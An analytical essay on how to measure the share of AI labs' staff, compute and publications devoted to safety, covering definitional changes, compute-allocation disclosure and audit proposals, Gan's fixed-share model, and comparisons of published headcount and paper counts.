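Anthropic's trust and safety team is now called Safeguards. This is mainly a renaming, but the new name also covers research, including the work on constitutional classifiers.

A new team name could mislead an analyst who reports trust and safety separately from safety research. Suppose a lab has 40 people enforcing its rules and ten designing classifiers, and starts to call all 50 "safeguards". If the analyst counts safeguards as safety research, the 40 enforcement staff are added to that category even though their work hasn't changed. The analyst could avoid this by counting the department's research and enforcement staff separately, whatever the company calls them.

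DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain changed which researchers counted as part of the lab, and such a change can alter the share working on safety. Suppose one group had 1,000 researchers, including 50 on safety, and the other had 1,500, including 30 on safety. The first group's safety share would be 5% before the merger, and the combined group's would be 3.2% afterwards. An outsider might conclude that the lab had cut its safety research, although the same 80 people were doing the same work.

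The merger causes a similar break in Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers, so the counts from before and after it are hard to compare.

### Embedded or separate safety staff

OpenAI's leaders present the 2026 changes as a way to make safety work more effective. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo quoted by WIRED that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles were much shorter. Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist.

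The argument has some merit. A safety researcher who joins a project while a model is still in training can suggest a change to the data or the reward. A separate team might find the same problem a week before release, when fixing it would be expensive and unpopular. Separation also doesn't guarantee resources. The Superalignment team had its own name, a famous leader and a public promise of compute, but it couldn't get the chips it asked for.

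Embedded researchers are less independent. They may depend for promotion on a manager whose main goal is to release the model, which makes it harder to say that the release should wait. Splitting the work by subject can also leave nobody responsible for risks that span more than one subject. Constantin criticizes OpenAI's arrangement for Preparedness on these grounds, saying that "no single team now holds the whole picture". For example, a biology team and a cybersecurity team might each approve a model without considering an attacker who uses it to break into a laboratory and then to misuse what is there.

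No public data show whether embedded or separate teams prevent more harm. The best arrangement probably depends on the task. People who fix models benefit from working beside the people who build them, while people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release need some distance from them. A lab can do both by embedding most of its safety researchers and keeping a small separate group whose managers have no stake in the launch.

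Outsiders can supply some independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols include a process for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. This may help check the company's judgement, but it doesn't show how many employees work on safety.

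Safety work can't be counted by team once the staff are embedded in other teams, as happened when Microsoft and Meta dispersed their responsible-AI staff. Critics say this makes the work impossible to count at all, but a lab could sample working days, as an auditor might do for a security team that protects both model weights and payroll data. If 25 people moved to product teams and spent 60% of their time on safety six months later, the lab could report 15 full-time equivalents. This is difficult because the company has to start keeping records before the move, and the product managers have to cooperate.

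### Keeping a series comparable

Companies should be free to improve their definitions of safety work. But if a lab changes its definition and publishes only the new figure, nobody can tell how much of the change is real. Financial accounting has a standard remedy, which is to restate earlier years when a company changes its accounting policy. A lab could do the same in three steps:

1. Publish the definition, including the tasks it covers, the denominator and the rule for people who divide their time.
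2. Recalculate past years under the new definition.
3. Report the figure under both definitions in the year of the change.

Suppose a lab counts only safety research as safety work through 2025, then adds trust and safety in 2026. It has 60 safety researchers throughout. Its trust and safety staff grow from 30 to 40 to 60, and its total workforce grows from 1,000 to 1,100 to 1,200.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
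|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| New definition | 9.0% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Published without restating | 6.0% | 5.5% | 10.0% |

Safety's share rose slightly over the year under the new definition and fell slightly under the old one. The near doubling in the bottom row comes mostly from the change in definition.

It is tempting to divide the jump of 4.5 percentage points into a part caused by the definition and a part caused by real change. But there are two ways to do it:

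*4.5 = (10.0 − 5.0) + (5.0 − 5.5) = 5.0 − 0.5*

*4.5 = (9.1 − 5.5) + (10.0 − 9.1) = 3.6 + 0.9*

In each line, the first bracket is the effect of the definition and the second is the real change. The real change is a fall of half a point under the old definition and a rise of almost a point under the new one. Both are correct, because safety research became a smaller part of the company while trust and safety became a larger part. This is a good reason to publish both series, so readers can see what grew.

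A lab that didn't keep the necessary records can't recalculate earlier figures under a new definition, but it could estimate them from a year for which it has figures under both definitions. In the example, the new definition gives twice the old share in 2026, so doubling the old share for 2025 gives an estimate of 10.9%. This is higher than the correct figure of 9.1% because trust and safety was a smaller part of the total in 2025 than in 2026. A lab that uses this method should label the result as an estimate and show the break in the series.

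When a lab closes or merges a team, it should explain where the people went. It could publish the team's size on its last day, how many people moved to each department, how many left the lab, and how much time those who stayed still spent on the original work six months later. Outsiders would have learned more from these figures for the 25 people reassigned from Superalignment than from the announcement that the team no longer existed.

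A lab can make a promise of future resources easier to check by defining its terms in advance. If it pledged 20% of its compute to safety work, it could state the total in chip-hours, the amount due each year and the kinds of projects that qualify. If it later counted other kinds of projects, it could report progress with and without them.

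## Rules for sorting compute into safety and capabilities

In autumn 2026, Anthropic published a partial breakdown of its research compute, and outside researchers proposed rules that would let an auditor check such a breakdown at any company. The researchers mainly wanted to limit the compute used to make AI more capable. The safety figure is partly a by-product of their rules, so it has some odd properties.

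### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate on September 17, days after Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company said it measured compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (R&D), as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic expected its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down, and planned to have outside evaluators monitor them.

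The denominator was the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D from July 13 to 20. In its ordinary sense, "AI R&D" excludes the compute used to answer customers, so safety's share of all compute must have been below 6%. The economist Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using Anthropic's stock market filing, that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year. If R&D had taken all of the other 73%, safety would have been about 4.4% of the total. But some of that 73% went to free users and to the company's own everyday use of Claude, so the true figure could easily be lower.

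The numerator is less clear because EconoTimes reports the percentage and the dates but doesn't list the tasks that Anthropic counted as safety work. Readers can't tell whether the 6% includes refusal training, dangerous-capability tests or the design of new classifiers. In the earlier post-training example, similar choices about what to count moved a lab's share from 5% to 34%.

Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute in the same week. Adding this to the 6% could count some compute twice, because work is classed as safety by its purpose, whether a person or an AI did it. An AI agent running an alignment experiment could fall into both categories.

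According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic said that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't directly measure the total effort. That caveat is reasonable. If each safety researcher used half as much compute as the average colleague, 6% of the compute would correspond to about 11% of the research staff. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing safety's share of compute and of research staff for the same week.

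### Defining capabilities activities

The most detailed attempt at a definition covers work that makes AI more capable, rather than safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) sought a definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use to slow AI development, which supporters call pacing. Under such a definition, limiting capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to AI progress.

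Westover and Sheffield reject one very simple definition that would meet all of these aims, which is to count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They argue that a company under a limit should be able to put its remaining compute into safety, and that outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt certain kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" matters because an exemption for anything with a safety purpose would cover a frontier training run whose managers said that safety research needed the model.

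The rules err toward counting safety work as capabilities rather than the reverse. Suppose a lab uses 70,000 chip-hours a week on R&D and a law limits its capabilities activities to 20,000. If an auditor wrongly counts a 1,000-hour safety project as capabilities, the lab has to give up 1,000 hours of something, and the error can't grow much beyond that project. If the auditor wrongly accepts a method of improving training data as safety work, the lab can move as much as 50,000 hours into that method as soon as it notices the mistake, and the limit stops working.

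That reasoning is sound for setting a limit but not for measuring the share of resources that goes to safety, because someone who wants to know how much safety work a lab does has no reason to prefer an underestimate. The leftover category, non-capabilities R&D, isn't a reliable minimum for safety work either, because it can include narrow product development. A lab could double it by redesigning a shopping assistant, without doing any more safety work.

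Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for their purpose, since a theorist working on a laptop would barely affect compliance with a limit on chips. But their definition is of little help to an analyst counting people, who still has to classify the theorist.

If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities, the one for narrow product development, or both. Dropping the safety exemption would end arguments over whether a project is about safety, but all safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same limited compute. A report under that rule also couldn't show what share of a lab's compute goes to safety, because it would have no category for safety research.

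### Logging, sorting, publishing and checking

A definition is of little use if nobody can check how compute is used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the company used the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute they can't see. Lifland considers publishing the reports desirable but less essential than verifying them, since a regulator could enforce a limit using private reports.

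Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure with four steps.

**Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips. For an R&D job, the record includes the owner, the chip type, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents that the job started. For a customer's request, the record includes the account, the model, the amount of text and whether that text is later used in training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed to keep no data for that customer. The record of a monitoring job links to the work that the job monitors.

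The links to agents would help a lab divide the cost of building an automated researcher between the teams that use it.

The company first converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose safety researchers use 1,000 hours on H100s while a capabilities team uses 1,000 hours on newer chips that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety's share is 50% in raw hours but 29% in H100-equivalent hours.

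AI systems and people then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. Finally, the company estimates how much compute was idle, for example because new racks were not yet in use or spare chips were held in reserve in case others failed.

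The detailed categories are less strict than the general definition. They allow non-capabilities R&D to have "minimal" capabilities externalities, and they count internal use of a model as safety if it has no "significant" ones. A safety project that made a model very slightly better at coding would therefore be capabilities work under the general definition but could be non-capabilities R&D under the categories. Dean and Larsen accept that there are many edge cases, but say the exact definition isn't very important as long as companies can't get large capability gains from compute they labelled as something else.

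**Disclosure.** The company publishes its breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description.

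Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to go through a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They hope chief executives and boards would check their own companies more carefully if they could be liable for mistakes.

An independent auditor verifies the result. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company might run experiments on compute outside the reported total, or present capabilities work as something else. They argue additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

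An error of that size would be tolerable when checking a limit on capabilities compute, but not when measuring the share that goes to safety. In their example, capabilities R&D takes 64% of all compute and non-capabilities R&D takes 4%. If the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the entire amount for safety. Even if it is only 6% of the capabilities figure, it is almost 4% of all compute. Auditors could confirm that most of the lab's compute went to capabilities and still be unable to tell a modest safety programme from almost none.

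### The arithmetic of the example

Larsen and Dean's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), includes an example that divides a company's compute into six parts, before and after a large cut in capabilities R&D. A copy of the proposal is on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
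| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training has its own row because it both serves a customer and improves the next model. Larsen and Dean count it towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before the cut and 20% after.

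If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, the company can calculate its safety share in at least three ways.

| Numerator and denominator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research ÷ all compute | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Safety research ÷ all R&D | 5.9% (4 of 68) | 36.7% (11 of 30) |
| Safety research and classifiers ÷ all R&D and classifiers | 11.1% (8 of 72) | 53.7% (22 of 41) |

The middle row has the same form as Anthropic's figure, and its 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6%. This doesn't confirm Anthropic's estimate, because Dean and Larsen's split is only an illustration.

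The second column shows how using R&D as the denominator can mislead during a slowdown. Safety research gets 2.75 times as much compute after the cut, but its share of R&D rises more than sixfold because capabilities R&D shrinks so much. If the company made the same cut but gave all the freed compute to customers, safety research would still have 4% of all compute, yet its share of R&D would rise from 5.9% to 17.4% (4 of 23). A journalist could then report that the company had tripled its commitment to safety.

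Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### RLHF, interpretability and evaluations under the strict rule

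*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)*, an economic paper on the same tradeoffs, sorts research by subject and counts alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation as safety. A rule that counted any work with a capability benefit as capabilities would reclassify much of this research.

Most RLHF would move from safety to capabilities. InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, so its training would count as capabilities work even though OpenAI's alignment team did it. Refusal training is more likely to stay under safety, because it mostly teaches a model when not to use its abilities. But the compute log records whole training jobs, and many labs may train refusals and maths in the same job. A strict auditor would then count the whole job as capabilities.

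The strict rule would give the lab in the earlier post-training example a safety share between 4% and 7%, depending on how it organised its training runs and whether its research on the failures of human feedback also produced better assistants. The lab would therefore have a reason to run refusal training separately, even if training everything together made a safer model.

Interpretability is difficult to classify because its capability effects may come later and at other organisations, as they did with Anthropic's work on induction heads. An auditor who has to finish a report in two weeks can't wait for them. Taken literally, "any positive capabilities effects" might exclude nearly all basic interpretability, since almost any insight into how models work could help someone build a better one. A workable rule would have to be based on the effects the lab could reasonably expect. Goodfire's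 method of filtering training updates would then count as capabilities work, because better learning is one of its aims, while a study of how a small model recalls names would not.

How to classify an evaluation depends on what the lab does with the results. Testing whether a finished model can help make a weapon, in order to choose safeguards, has little effect on capability. Running a coding benchmark to choose between two training methods is part of capabilities research. Elicitation falls between the two, because a lab that builds a better agent for a hacking test may later give that agent to its customers. The log can help if it shows that a later training job used the test's code or transcripts. By then, though, the lab may already have published a figure that includes the test as safety work, and would have to correct it.

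### The cost to dual-use safety work

A rule like this could discourage some of the most useful safety research. Suppose a team has a training method that makes models much more honest and slightly better at reasoning. Under a limit on capabilities compute, the project would have to compete with work that managers can justify by pointing to a benchmark. A less useful project with no capability benefit wouldn't face that competition, so a lab might fund it instead. The rule would be hardest on methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning those that make models both safer and more capable. Supporters of this approach most want researchers to look for such methods because companies adopt them willingly.

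Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives implies that the honesty project should count as capabilities work. That label doesn't ban the project or mean that it lacks value. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company still has 19% of its compute for capabilities R&D, which would leave room for the honesty project if the company valued it. Exempting dual-use work would be risky, because almost any capabilities team could find some safety benefit to mention.

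I think that answer works for a limit but only partly for a published safety share, because a lab would raise its share by dropping the honesty project and spending the same compute on something less useful.

Listing dual-use work on a separate line within the capabilities total would deal with most of this. Anyone interested in safety could see the honesty project, and the company would gain no room under the limit by moving other projects onto that line. The company might still move them for publicity, so the random sample of projects should also cover dual-use work.

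### Gan's model of fixed safety shares

Several proposals would require labs to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety. Gan models how much a regulator would lose by fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works.

The model follows one lab through an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability advances at the rate

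*speed = φ × (x × K)^ε*

where *x* is the share of compute in capability research, *K* is total compute, and *φ* is how productive the current model makes research. Gan sets *ε* at 0.5, so halving *x* slows progress by about 29%, not by half. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, which makes early safety work more valuable than late safety work.

The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the lab never changes its allocation. Gan takes this as a starting point rather than a forecast. The regulator can reduce the risk by moving compute into safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51.0%.

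Gan then has the regulator choose a constant allocation without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. They differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether its findings still apply to stronger models. The cost of not knowing is

*regret = risk under the fixed rule − risk under the best rule for the true description*

In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, where it does, the regret reaches 5.9 points under the same limit on lost services, if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of the period.

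The reason is that if some of the safety compute also advances capability, safety work slows progress less than it appears to, and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this could justify a larger safety share, but one who had already fixed the share would leave that extra safety research undone. Finding out whether safety work advances capability would remove the whole 5.9 points, but learning whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce them at all.

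These results compare only constant shares from a limited set of options, so they don't show that a fixed share is nearly as good as a flexible one. The front-loaded plan did much better than the constant one even when everything was known. However, the results strengthen the case for recording dual-use work separately, since a regulator would need that information to set the share well.

Gan also points out that safety research is difficult to tell from capability research, but the model assumes that compute in the safety share goes to safety research. A lab could report a 14.8% safety share by relabelling some of its capability research, without changing its risk.

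## How far the share moves with the definition

The table describes an invented lab with 4,000 employees. All its numbers are invented too, but it has the same kinds of staff as a real lab. The table starts with the work that almost everyone counts as safety work and adds one group of staff at a time.

| Work added to the count | People added | Running total | Share of 4,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
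| Alignment and interpretability | 100 | 100 | 2.5% |
| Evaluations | 60 | 160 | 4% |
| RLHF | 120 | 280 | 7% |
| Responsible AI | 40 | 320 | 8% |
| Trust and safety | 200 | 520 | 13% |
| Security | 150 | 670 | 16.75% |
| Legal, compliance and policy | 130 | 800 | 20% |

The share rises eightfold from the top row to the bottom, even though everyone's job stays the same. Including responsible AI adds only one percentage point, compared with five for trust and safety, so the long-debated question of whether fairness belongs to AI safety affects the share less than any other choice here.

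The share also depends on the denominator. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 employees are research staff. The 100 people in alignment and interpretability are then 10% of research staff but 2.5% of all employees, so the lab could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be right. If everyone in evaluations and RLHF is also a researcher, the count of 280 is 28% of research staff, compared with 7% of all employees. But the lab couldn't divide the count of 800 by 1,000, because it includes lawyers and moderators, most of whom aren't researchers.

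The gap between the two denominators will probably widen as labs hire more salespeople. In early March 2026, sales-related jobs made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7% (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). These figures count listings, and one listing can lead to ten hires or none. If the invented lab hires another 1,000 people, including 120 researchers, and 12 of those join alignment and interpretability, that group will still be 10% of research staff (112 of 1,120), but its share of the whole company will fall from 2.5% to 2.2%.

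### Partial counting

The table counts each person fully or not at all. Partial counting gives each person a weight, *w*, from 0 to 1:

*safety share = (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ) ÷ n*

where *n* is the number of employees.

A weight, the share of someone's work counted as safety, can be a measurement or a judgement. If an engineer spends two days a week on evaluations and three on a product, the weight is 0.4, and time records could confirm it. If an engineer spends the whole week on RLHF, which serves both safety and other goals, a weight of 0.4 is a judgement about how much of that work to credit to safety, and time records can't settle it. A lab that publishes weights should say which kind each one is.

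When people disagree about a weight, the lab can use the lowest and highest values that someone could reasonably defend. The lowest weights give a lower bound for the share, and the highest give an upper bound. The weights below are illustrative, except that the range for security matches the earlier example of a team that protects both model weights and payroll data.

| Group | People | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Fewest counted | Most counted |
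|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluations | 60 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| RLHF | 120 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Responsible AI | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Trust and safety | 200 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Security | 150 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 30 | 120 |
| Legal, compliance and policy | 130 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 800 | | | 172 | 493 |
| Share of 4,000 staff | | | | 4.3% | 12.3% |

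The lab would then report a share between 4.3% and 12.3%, depending on what it counts as safety work. The middle of this range is no more likely to be right than the ends. Better time records could narrow the range for security, but not for trust and safety, where the disagreement is about whether moderation is safety work at all.

Bounds can also make two labs look harder to compare than they are. Suppose a second lab is identical except that 50 of its staff work on alignment instead of product. Its range of 5.6% to 13.6% mostly overlaps with the first lab's. Yet if the same weights are applied to both labs, the second lab's share is 1.25 percentage points higher for any choice of weights.

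*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) already uses partial counting for papers. It credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced the count of safety and reliability papers at five AI companies by a third, from 383 to 255, and the count of their other generative AI papers from 2,157 to 1,272. Because the other papers fell proportionally more, safety's share rose from 15.1% to 16.7%.

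### Two counts of people

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 18, 2026) gave a widely noticed tally of 373 safety staff at four leading labs. Olson called the tally a "rough estimate" and argued that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money spent on making AI more powerful.

According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mentat points out that the column's counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined which jobs count as safety roles, although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

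In the invented lab, 3.4% would fall between the share for alignment and interpretability alone and the share with evaluations added. A broad definition would give the same figure at labs with fewer safety staff, so we can't infer that Olson used a narrow one.

The combined figure also doesn't show the large differences between companies. Mentat mentions reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If the tally used similar numbers, more than half of the 373 worked at OpenAI, and we can infer almost nothing about xAI from the 3.4%.

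*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gave much lower numbers for some of the same companies. It estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety worldwide and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Its technical estimates were 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. It also listed ten governance staff each for OpenAI and DeepMind, but none for Anthropic.

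The analyst looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an "intuitive guess". For organisations that also did other things, the analyst guessed what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety. These guesses could be far off. The analysis lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who worked there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI.

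At the big labs, the analyst counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work. This narrow definition probably explains much of the difference between the 25 people at OpenAI in the 2025 analysis and the roughly 200 in the reports that Mentat mentions. OpenAI may also have hired safety staff between the two counts, but the invented lab shows that definitions alone can produce an eightfold gap.

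*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is less reliable on the trend than on the totals. It assumes that every organisation had always been its current size, so DeepMind's 30 people appear in every year from 2010. This makes the early field look too large, so the reported growth of 21% a year in technical staff may be too low.

### Counting publications instead

Outsiders can read what a lab publishes but not its staff records. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. Using only the titles, a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time.

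The share of safety publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dated from around 2023, but acknowledged that the share might have fallen because its capabilities staff started publishing more. A commenter noted that the study missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company puts many of its safety posts. The three companies' levels are also hard to compare because a post on a company's main blog is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers.

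Titles are also weak evidence. The title of the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, doesn't show that OpenAI's alignment team did the work. Rounding then discards the model's uncertainty. If ten posts each have a 40% chance of being about safety, the study counts none of them, although the best estimate is four. Adding up the probabilities, a form of partial counting, would have avoided this.

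Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, made the more basic objection that the important question was how much of the labs' work on frontier language models was about safety. Little of that work is published, because labs keep most of their capabilities research private. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research that it can publish freely, which makes safety a smaller share of its public output.

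His objection is easy to express as a formula. If a lab has *s* safety projects and *c* other projects, and publishes a fraction *p* of the first and *q* of the second, then

*safety's share of publications = sp ÷ (sp + cq)*

Suppose a lab has 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, so safety is 10% of its research. If it publishes half of its safety projects and 5% of its capabilities projects, safety makes up 53% of its publications (10 of 19). If it then publishes 10% of its capabilities projects instead, safety's share of publications falls to 36% (10 of 28), although the research is the same. A trend like Anthropic's could come entirely from such a change.

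Delaney and colleagues warned that their count of papers also left out unpublished safety work, which a company may keep private to protect a commercial advantage or because nobody has time to write it up. So *p* is unknown too, and an outsider would need to know both fractions to correct the published share.

Even a published paper can be hard to assign to a company. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences and found that 4.2% were about safety. Google DeepMind led 42 of these safety papers, but 107 had at least one DeepMind author. Either number is a fair count of DeepMind's safety papers, depending on whether the count is meant to cover only work the company led or all work it contributed to.

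### How often classifiers agree

Two people sorting the same lab's work independently might put many projects in different categories. There seem to be no published figures on how often people disagree when classifying staff or compute, but there are some for research papers.

The best evidence comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which examines whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. Silva used a DeepSeek model to sort 69,290 conference papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Silva defined safety narrowly, based on the severe risks in frontier developers' safety policies. A second model, Gemma 4, then classified a sample using the same instructions.

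The two models agreed on the category for 95% of papers, after weighting the sample to match the full collection. Some agreement would happen by chance, particularly when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the four categories it was 0.85, which is high.

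The models did much worse at judging whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper or only a side note. They agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72%. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, and a measure less affected by this gave 0.79. The difficulty is still relevant to labs because safety is one of several goals in many of the disputed projects.

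When safety work is rare, two auditors can also agree about most employees but disagree seriously about which ones do safety work. Suppose each auditor counts 200 of the invented lab's 4,000 employees as safety staff, but only 100 people are on both lists. The auditors report the same safety share, 5%, and agree on 95% of employees, mostly because both exclude the same 3,700 people. Yet half of the people on each list are missing from the other, and kappa is 0.47.

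Both of Silva's models worked from the same definitions, so their agreement shows that the definitions were clear, not that other researchers would accept them. Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected papers for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked them with a language model. Silva's collection included 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety, but only 27.3% of these counted as safety under Silva's definition.

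Most of the rest fell under reliability (31.0%) or general machine learning (32.1%), mainly because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and related topics as safety. The two studies' labels matched for 81.1% of the ethics papers, so the disagreement was mostly about the boundaries of safety. Silva published the reliability category separately, which lets readers who prefer a broader definition add it back.

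Even broad definitions can differ. ETO, a data project at CSET, defines AI safety research as work to make AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This covers bias and explainability but usually not public policy, which Strauss and colleagues include. ETO says its numbers are estimates because there is no objective definition of AI safety research.

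The share also depends on how researchers apply a definition. Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "evaluation", "testing" and "bias", which kept roughly half of their 9,439 papers. They then used a language model to filter out about two thirds of those, leaving 1,178, or 12.5% of the original collection. The keyword search alone would have given a safety share several times as high.

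### What to check before comparing two shares

The published counts differ in most of the ways that matter.

| Count | What it covers | How it identifies safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson | Employees of four labs | Undisclosed | 3.4% |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety staff worldwide | Full-time teams, with sizes guessed from public information | About 600 people |
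| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies | Broad definition, keywords and a language model | 16.7%, after dividing credit among authors |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow definition, titles and abstracts | 4.2% |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow definition, titles and abstracts | 3.1% |

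The last two counts are fairly comparable when they cover the same year. For 2025, they are 6.1% and 6.4%. This agreement is reassuring but not very surprising, because both counts used similar definitions, overlapping conferences and models from the same developer.

Before comparing the safety shares of two labs, a reader needs to know:

- the unit, and exactly what the denominator includes, such as contractors or sales staff
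- which kinds of work count, with the rule for borderline cases
- how the count treats people and projects that are only partly about safety
- the date or period, and whether the definition changed during it
- who did the classifying, what evidence they used and how often a second classifier agreed
- for a combined figure, the numbers for each company
- for publications, which outlets the count covers and how it assigns papers with authors from several organisations

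Olson's 3.4% from March 2026 is a share of all employees at four companies, while Anthropic's 6% from July is a share of one company's research compute in a single week. The difference between them is therefore not evidence that any lab changed its safety effort.
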